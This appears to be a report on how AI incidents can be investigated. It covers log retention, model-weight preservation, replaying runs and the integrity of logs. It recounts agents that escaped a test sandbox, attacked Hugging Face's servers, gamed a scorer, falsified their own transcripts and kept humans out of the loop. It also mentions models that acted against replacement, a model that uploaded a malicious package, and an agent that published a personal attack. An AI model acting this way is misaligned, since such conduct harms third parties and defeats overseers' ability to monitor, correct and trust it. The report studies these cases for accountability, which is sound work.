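Anthropic keeps flagged Claude text for two years and the classifier score for seven. In the fifth year, an investigator may therefore be able to learn that a classifier flagged a possible violation, but not read the flagged text. The de-identified copies that Anthropic keeps for training also reach their limit around then. They may have been of little use even earlier, because an investigator has to connect a transcript to a particular user and day.

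Records of some everyday office work last longer than any of these. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations access to their staff's records. For organisations that use it, Anthropic stores transcripts of the sessions that employees run on their own machines with Claude Code, its coding agent, for six years by default. A record of a programmer's session could therefore last six years, when the same task sent through the ordinary API would have been deleted within a month, and this difference is unrelated to how dangerous the task was.

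Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when the danger is greater. Developers and deployers would keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation seemed necessary. The initial period would be longer when an agent makes financial decisions, has access to a user's accounts or views material related to weapons, even if nobody has reported an incident. This seems better than one period for all logs, since it doesn't depend on a classifier noticing the problem.

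### Who holds which part of the record

Even where nobody has deleted anything, the record is usually split among several parties. The developer may have the model's full reasoning, which users and deployers often can't see. The deployer has the system prompt and the scaffolding. According to OpenAI's documentation, data that an agent sends to another company's tool is subject to that company's retention policy. Claude's tools for running commands and operating a computer run in the customer's environment, so the customer stores the screenshots and files. Users know which accounts they connected and which permissions they granted, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask them for such details, as ordinary software does after a crash.

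When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models from several companies, the retained data stays with Amazon. Deployers can also switch off the logs that would help them most. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes developer-owned logs of whole exchanges with Gemini. These logs are on by default for new projects, but the project's owner can turn them off at any time. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see all the signs of an incident.

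A case from February 2026 shows what can remain unknown when an outsider has none of the private records. An agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the volunteer and published a personal attack under its own persona. AI Investigations reports that nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent, and that people still dispute how much it acted on its own.

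The public could see the rejected change and the attack, but very different causes could explain both. The operator may have ordered the attack, which would be misuse. The operator may have given the agent a combative personality and told it to defend its work, which would make the instructions ambiguous. Or the agent may have retaliated although its instructions plainly ruled that out. The system prompt and message history would help greatly in deciding between these causes, but an unknown person held them. The model's provider may have had a copy for a while, but an investigator who can't name the account has no obvious way to ask for it.

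### The case for deleting sooner

Keeping logs for years would make such investigations easier, but most of what the logs contain has nothing to do with any incident. They include what people tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and the source code, legal advice and unpublished accounts that companies send. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. Some must follow rules on who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. If another company starts holding their sensitive data, they may also have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts.

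Providers can also collect far more than they need. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) covers a coding agent called Grok Build, which in one test uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. The company responded by wiping the data, which its customers probably wanted but which may have made the incident harder to investigate. Axios found it unclear how many users the uploads had affected, how long the company had stored the data and whether anyone had looked at it.

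One compromise is to keep a random sample. OpenAI may do this under one of its arrangements, in which it retains flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If a provider kept 1 percent of all runs and a fault affected 1,000 runs, it would expect to have about ten examples, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. Sampling is therefore useful for studying a recurring fault, but not for explaining a single disaster, because there is a 99 percent chance that the transcript of that run was not kept. The provider would also have to sample whole runs, because a few scattered requests from a long task would rarely include both the instruction and the action.

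Another compromise is to keep only what the classifiers flag. This favours evidence of misuse and relies on automated systems to detect the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. That figure covers service failures, so it may not apply to misbehaviour by a model, but a model that hides what it has done should be harder to flag than a server that stops responding.

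Sealed storage has attracted the most investment. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered systems in which the customer stores the transcripts and automated programs search them for signs of misuse, although *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) had presented the companies as rivals on data retention. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the transcripts.

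This addresses the privacy objection well, and it could preserve more than the old 30-day logs did if customers chose to keep the sealed records for years. However, it gives control of the evidence to the customer, who may be misusing the model or may fear a lawsuit from the people its agent harmed. A better version for investigators would set a minimum storage period and specify in advance who could order the records opened.

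Courts can already order companies to preserve and disclose records. In 2025, during the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court required the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that users were angry to discover it. The programmer Simon Willison warned that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies a court order couldn't override. Requiring a legal order limits who can read the records, but it only works if the records still exist when the court issues the order. A log kept for 30 days has usually been deleted by the time someone has noticed the harm, found a lawyer and persuaded a judge.

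## Who keeps old model weights, and is a saved model enough to replay an incident?

A transcript records what a model did on one occasion. To learn what would have made it act differently, investigators have to run the model again, which they can do only if someone kept its weights.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public and, from then on, of every model it deploys for "significant internal use". The promise holds for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave four reasons. In tests, some Claude models had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. Most speculatively, models might have preferences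 or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic didn't list explaining past incidents as a reason, although the research reason comes close.

When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and stores the answers with the weights. These interviews will probably be of little help to investigators, because the company acknowledges that the context can bias the answers, and the weights don't record what happened in a particular customer's session.

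A company may store a model without keeping it available for use. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports an exception that Anthropic made when it formally retired that model on 5 January 2026, keeping it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found it compelling, and did not commit to doing the same for other models. Investigators most need to be able to run the models involved in unexplained incidents, and those models may be neither popular nor public.

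### What other companies have promised

OpenAI says it normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model from its API and at least three months' notice for a specialised variant, though preview models may get only two weeks. It appears to have made no public promise about what happens to the weights afterwards. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on its developer forum, asks it to publish a policy on this.

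Google and Meta don't seem to have made such a promise either. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Mowshowitz called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". He assumed that Anthropic had been keeping its weights all along. Other companies may be doing the same without announcing it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and the company soon brought it back, so it evidently hadn't deleted the model.

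A product name is a poor guide to which version of a model survives. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but remained in the API. Someone studying the excessively flattering GPT-4o of April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew, would still need the company to have saved that version.

The survival of open-weight models doesn't depend on a developer's promise to keep them. Anyone can download the weights, so many people have copies and no company can delete them all. However, businesses often train an open model further or compress it before using it, and the altered version may exist only on their own servers. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the company had released no open weights as of July 2026, so no such copies of its models exist. Mowshowitz doesn't expect Anthropic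 to release even its retired models, because they would reveal trade secrets.

### Models that a promise may miss

In 2026, four Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and the company's promise to keep model weights may not cover all of them. It appears to cover Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which were production models. The third, an internal research model, qualifies only if its use was "significant", which the promise doesn't define. The fourth was an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, and the promise may extend only to the version that Anthropic eventually released.

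Anthropic still had the internal model when it investigated and reran it many times. By September it had not examined the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, partly because the checkpoint came from an older model with quite different training.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, only a small number of its staff used this model, and it was never meant for release. A promise to keep model weights, if worded like Anthropic's, might well not have covered it.

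OpenAI kept the model anyway. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the whole model family. It then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. A day later the company found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use, so a developer may not have a complete list of its own model versions even during an emergency.

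A related version is a poor substitute for a missing model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. An investigator with only Mythos 5.1 would have greatly underestimated how often Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm.

### What storage costs

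The cost of storage is a weak reason to discard checkpoints. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary backup drive. An investigator who only wants to rerun the model needs just those 2 terabytes. Resuming training also requires the training state. Under one common method, this adds three 4-byte numbers for each parameter (a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages from earlier training steps), which brings the total to 14 terabytes.

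There is little published evidence on what it costs to store model weights. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on whether Anthropic's policy would benefit AI systems themselves, reports asking three chatbots what it would cost to store one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each put the figure below $100 a year. Chatbots are weak evidence for a price, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size, but storage would still be a small expense for an AI company if the true cost were several times higher. If a 2-terabyte checkpoint cost $100 a year to store, a company could keep 1,000 of them for $100,000 a year. By comparison, METR used about $400,000 worth of API credits during its brief investigation at OpenAI.

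Running old models costs far more than storing them. Mowshowitz points to the engineering work of keeping an old model compatible with current systems and the expense of holding hardware ready for requests. Public access requires both indefinitely, but an investigation may need the model for only a few weeks, and investigators can wait while engineers get it running.

### What else a replay needs

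Weights are useless without the software that runs them. *Model weight preservation* uses "weights" as shorthand for the weights themselves, the architecture (the plan of calculations that uses them) and the inference code that carries out those calculations. An investigator also needs the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive the wrong numbers for the words in the transcript.

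A model's behaviour also depends on the system around it. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) lists data, configurations and policies among the reasons AI systems are hard to reproduce. Safety filters are another part of that system, and Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their tests without the classifiers that guard their public products. If an investigator reran one of these models with the filters on, the filters might block the attack, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had refused. Filters can also obstruct the investigation. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, it had trouble with the model's cybersecurity classifiers until OpenAI provided access without them.

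Some of the conditions a replay needs are easy to overlook. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The internal research model searched for the missing target and ended up attacking unrelated systems. A replay without that timer might never reach the attack.

In the Mythos 5 run, software condensed the earlier conversation twice. Anthropic later reran the model from many points in the transcript and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Its answers almost never acknowledged this possibility just before the second condensation, but about 40 percent did just afterwards. An investigator therefore needs both the full history and the condensed text the model was working from.

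Repairs after an incident can remove other conditions that a replay needs. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws to the vendor and helped test the patches, so a replay with an up-to-date copy would probably fail at the first step. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the research environment and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, database and storage. These measures were sensible for security, but they dismantled the setting in which the agents had acted. After agents compromised Artifactory in an earlier incident on 26 June, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and preserved its storage, which is much more useful for reconstructing the setting later.

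The number of agents also makes the incident harder to replay. METR found that about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. To replay even one agent, an investigator would need every message it read, in order. Replaying the group would require running all the agents together, and a small change in one agent's message could alter what hundreds of others did next.

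### Why the same input can give a different answer

Even with every component in place, a replay may not match the original. Models usually choose each token at random from among the likely ones. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always take the most probable token, but in practice the same request often still produces different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

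Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Running a model involves a vast number of additions. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier, and the software may group the additions differently when the batch size changes. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

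Thinking Machines found that the calculation repeats exactly if the whole batch of requests is the same, although many engineers had blamed differing results on the chips' parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. No user controls which requests other people send at the same moment, and a transcript of one user's session doesn't record them.

The company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that they got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. They then changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical, according to *The Unseen Variable*. The change makes the model slower. A forum post, also titled *Defeating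 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, mentions a task that took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Exact repetition is therefore possible, but only if the company was already using the slower software when the incident happened. It would also have to keep the same hardware and software versions, since changing either can alter the arithmetic. Few companies are likely to accept a 60 percent delay on ordinary traffic to help a future investigation.

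Small differences add up over a long run. The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. If a replay had a 99.9 percent chance of repeating each action exactly, it would have about a 15 percent chance of repeating all of them. At 99 percent per action, the chance would be about six in a billion. Investigators can avoid most of this problem by rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript and counting how often it takes the action in question, which doesn't require an identical run.

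This method requires a complete record up to the chosen point. Most of the transcripts METR received were missing small pieces of the agent's activity, partly because the containers the agents worked in had reset. If a missing piece was a message that changed an agent's plan, a rerun from a later point would start from the wrong situation.

### When the outside world has moved on

Outside services are harder to restore than the model. During its run, Mythos 5 tried many email providers, looked for a phone number it could use and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Investigators can't count on the security scanners that installed it to do so again, and a replay using live services would repeat the attack.

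Investigators need stand-ins for these services. Anthropic had a Claude model write the replies the tools would have returned, but warned that such replies cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. This matters especially because a central question was whether Mythos 5 knew it was on the real internet. Newer models that Anthropic tested in a full simulation took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right about that, so the result may reveal little about how they would act on the real internet.

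Recorded replies are better evidence than invented ones, but a recording only contains replies to requests the model made in the original run. If the model visits a different web page or tries a different password in a rerun, someone has to make up the response.

### The risk of keeping a dangerous model

The mathematician Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts much of the case for Anthropic's policy of preserving model weights but raises an objection the company had left out. Suppose a company discovers after releasing a model that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. The company would need to shut the model down quickly, and any stored copy would remain a danger because outsiders could steal the weights, or the model itself or a related one could smuggle them out. Häggström argues that keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, and that Anthropic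 shouldn't have made its promise if such a situation is plausible.

*Model weight preservation* finds this fairly compelling and prefers a promise with safety exceptions, which it also considers more credible than an absolute promise. A reader who replied to Häggström suggested keeping the dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could study it for a time, perhaps until a fixed deletion date.

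OpenAI's encrypted storage partly achieves this, but such security can also limit an investigation. METR's team arrived on 29 July, after OpenAI had locked the internal model away. It relied mainly on transcripts and the contents of the message board, which could show what the agents had done and the reasons they had written down. To test those reasons properly, the team would have needed to run the locked model.

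Sealed storage with supervised access seems the best option for most models. The danger from theft should shrink as models of similar ability become widely available, so a company could start with strict controls and relax them later. Häggström's objection remains strong for a model whose theft could lead to mass deaths, because nobody can recall stolen weights. In that case, the company could run the most important experiments, keep the results and then delete the model. Later investigators would be unable to study the model with better methods, but that loss is smaller than the harm a theft could cause.

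### If the company disappears

Anthropic's promise may not outlast the company. If Anthropic failed, its weights could pass to a buyer with no interest in old incidents, or be lost when no one paid to store them. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to having others take over the weights until they are safe to release. One commentator he quotes, known as Janus, proposes that a trusted third party could also run the old models.

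Software suppliers sometimes deposit their source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. A national archive or a government AI institute could hold model weights on similar terms. The deposit would have to include the inference code, the tokenizer and anything else a replay needs, and someone should check from time to time that the model still runs.

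A second copy gives thieves a second target, and developers will worry about their trade secrets. They could reduce both risks by depositing an encrypted copy with one institution and the key with another, so that a thief would have to break into both. A company that refuses to hand over any weights could still deposit a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, which wouldn't reveal the weights.

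## Can the surviving records be trusted, and who is allowed to read them?

A digital fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was taken, but it can't show that the contents were accurate. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced an unusual version of this problem, because the agents under investigation had been able to write to some of the records. Nearly all the other evidence belonged to OpenAI, which decided who could see it and what they could publish.

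### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on these looked for another way to pass. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, the package store, and some reached the internet the same day. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

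Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI didn't realise that the agents were its own until 20 July, after an alert about separate activity inside its systems, and it told the public the next day. It could have found out earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

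In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident misaligned behaviour brought on by a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. It cited as evidence that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so hard tasks may have mattered partly because they kept agents running. Training had contributed too. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for probing off-limits systems, and that both habits had become more common as training went on.

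OpenAI had also invited two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. The three investigators estimated that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that believed it was an intended part of the test. A few agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

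This looks like misalignment even in the narrow sense, although agents on the board gave each other assignments, which some may have treated as legitimate instructions. A researcher told the team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating this was outside the team's remit.

The accounts differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI and Hugging Face both described an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about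 60 percent and finding solutions or attempts for about 30 percent, but METR did not have time to check this sorting carefully.

The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted answers, storing the answers more securely should help, but it would do little about agents that already had the answers and wanted to pass them off as honest work. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions because it had no access to their reasoning. OpenAI had that access, so it is harder to explain why its account is simpler.

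### Six days at OpenAI

The outside team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. At OpenAI's request, the team also considered whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later.

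The team did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. Its scope also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the break-in at OpenAI itself after 13 July.

The team worked on OpenAI's premises and interviewed nine of its researchers. It could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved greatly.

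| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30 percent, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 percent |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what this selection had missed, the team took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. The team could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the board, using a simple search that the team could understand and check.

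The team then repeated the test with 100 random messages and found the author of 99. If even 5 percent of all messages had no author in the transcripts, the chance of doing that well would have been about 4 percent. This is an easy and convincing way to check whether a company has handed over everything. It works because the board and the transcripts are separate records. But it can't detect messages removed before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much, but couldn't rule it out.

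No human could have read the material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the board contained 1.2 million entries, which the team pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team spot-checked this analysis and found serious errors, including a draft chart that was missing a large amount of data.

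GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. According to METR, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was. The team noticed no deliberate lies but doubted that it would have caught them. Rereading a random sample with another company's model would have been a useful check, because that model would have had no part in the events and would be less likely to share the same biases.

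The order of events was also partly an estimate. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The team estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to show when the attack accelerated, but they might not show which of two agents acted first if the actions were only a few seconds apart.

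### When the suspect can write to the log

METR estimates that the agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the team read. The cases it found were small and easy to spot, though it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference, and the outside team hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. A later investigator would need to ask OpenAI whether the transcripts it gave the team were the ones its monitors read.

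A log that the system under investigation can write to is like a suspect's statement. It may be true and very informative, but it needs independent confirmation. Some entries deserve more trust than others. When an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then continued it, the entry counted against the agent, which makes it more credible than an excuse would be.

A log can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied records written by scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. One widely used program, SWE-agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although every record looked complete.

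Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. Two of the models flagged about half of the altered records. A third flagged 85 percent, but also 42 percent of the untouched ones. The human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37 percent. Yet the same models could use a record to identify the fault the agent had been working on 74 to 91 percent of the time. An investigator could easily mistake a convincing explanation for evidence that the record behind it was sound.

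### What a hash chain proves

The usual technical protection for a log is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different one. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint after entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. For example, suppose a log of the deleted monitor has three entries, whose text is represented by the numbers 14, 25 and 31. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 3 times the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. If h(0) is 0, the first fingerprint is 42, because 7 × 0 + 3 × 14 = 42. The second is 69, from 7 × 42 + 3 × 25 = 369, and the third is 76, from 7 × 69 + 3 × 31 = 576.

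| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 2 to 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The programmer asks for a faster program | 14 | 42 | 42 |
| 2. The model deletes the monitor | 25 | 69 | 72 |
| 3. The model reports that the tests pass | 31 | 76 | 97 |

Editing the second entry later changes the final fingerprint from 76 to 97. Removing the entry or swapping it with the third also changes the result. This example has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find a false entry that still gives 76. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so that search isn't practical.

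However, a forger who controls the whole file can change entry 2 and then recalculate everything after it. The chain is useful only if someone else already holds the final fingerprint, 76. For example, the company could send it to an outside auditor every hour without revealing the log's contents.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log protected by a secret key that changes with every entry. The logging machine uses the current key to authenticate an entry, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the original. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't work backwards from it to forge earlier entries. A trusted computer that knows the first key can recalculate all the others and check the whole log. But Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries made after the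 takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

A hash chain can prove that nobody altered an entry after the machine wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If the software had recorded the second entry as "the model deletes a temporary file", the fingerprints would still be consistent and the log would pass every check. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a program falsify its own records while keeping a hash chain over them. The program left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times.

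A chain also cannot prove that every event reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes this from its goals. A company may truthfully advertise a "tamper-proof" log that is missing much of what happened.

### Confirmation and custody

A second record written by someone else would fix both gaps. In their experiment, Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the model and the scaffolding. Comparing it with the scaffolding's own record revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copy of each call matched the ledger exactly, so an ordinary provider log can serve as the second record for as long as it is kept. This is another reason to regret short retention periods.

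*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server has no approval, which disproves the firm's claim if the server's log is complete. For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved the email. If investigators had only the agent's log, the second email would have looked approved.

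The Hugging Face investigation had some confirmation of this kind. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation, and had separately found the name of an OpenAI server and the account on that outside service. It is very hard to doubt that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because the two companies traced the same events using records that neither could have written for the other.

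According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a rented computer that the agents had taken over, and matched them with its own platform's logs. The agents had full control of the rented computer and could have altered its logs, so those logs are weaker evidence than Hugging Face's own, which are an independent record of any action that reached its systems. Actions that appear only in the rented computer's logs have less support.

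Even an accurate record loses value if nobody can say where it has been. A chain of custody records who collected each piece of evidence, from which machine and when, who has held it since, and what they did to it. For a digital file, it should also include a digital fingerprint taken at collection.

METR reports no such check on the transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the team saw no sign that it had. Everyone was working fast, so it would be unfair to infer bad intent from the missing check, but an investigator in 2031 will have only the same assurance. OpenAI could have avoided the doubt in July by giving an outside body the files' fingerprints. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a way to seal the record of a whole agent session with a signature and a timestamp from a trusted service. The outside service matters because people who check a log that the operator runs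 alone still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

### Who decides what outsiders can see

METR, the outside team, praised OpenAI and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It reports that staff answered questions during an unusually busy period and that it had access to more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The terms were also clearer than in some earlier work. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its post for approval. In 2026 the team secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and it opened its report with a statement on whether redactions had removed anything important.

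Critics replied that an investigation on these terms can't be called independent. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It limited the public report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than a hundred. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators accepted. Above all, OpenAI could have refused access entirely. Platformer called the access an additional voluntary step, and the company could refuse it next time.

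METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The report's content supports METR to some extent, since it contradicts OpenAI on the agents' motive and describes falsified transcripts that a reader of OpenAI's own account would not expect.

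The criticism is stronger for questions nobody asked. The team can say with some confidence what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June, which is probably what Hugging Face would most like to know. The amount of evidence also depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep supplying it. When the team asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead with what it had already supplied. If it hadn't changed its mind, the published findings would have rested on about 30 percent of the activity. The team didn't learn until its third visit that some transcripts were falsified.

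Readers outside both organisations have much less evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the agents' actual messages. METR says the instructions made clear that agents should use only one specified flaw in the target software. This is evidence against an ambiguous instruction being the cause, but outsiders can't check METR's account without the exact wording.

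METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and submit the worst for deeper investigation, The Decoder reports. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Investigators with a subpoena don't need OpenAI's invitation, and the subpoena can cover the decisions made in June as well as the events of July. The lawyers who receive the transcripts will still need someone who can interpret them, and the people best qualified to do so may be hoping OpenAI will invite them back.

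## What does the law require companies to keep, report and investigate?

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident, although no American law written for the most powerful AI models would have required it to. Three states require developers to report certain incidents, but don't require them to establish the cause or keep the evidence. The European Union asks for more, though largely through a voluntary code of practice.

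### What counts as a reportable incident

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
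- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

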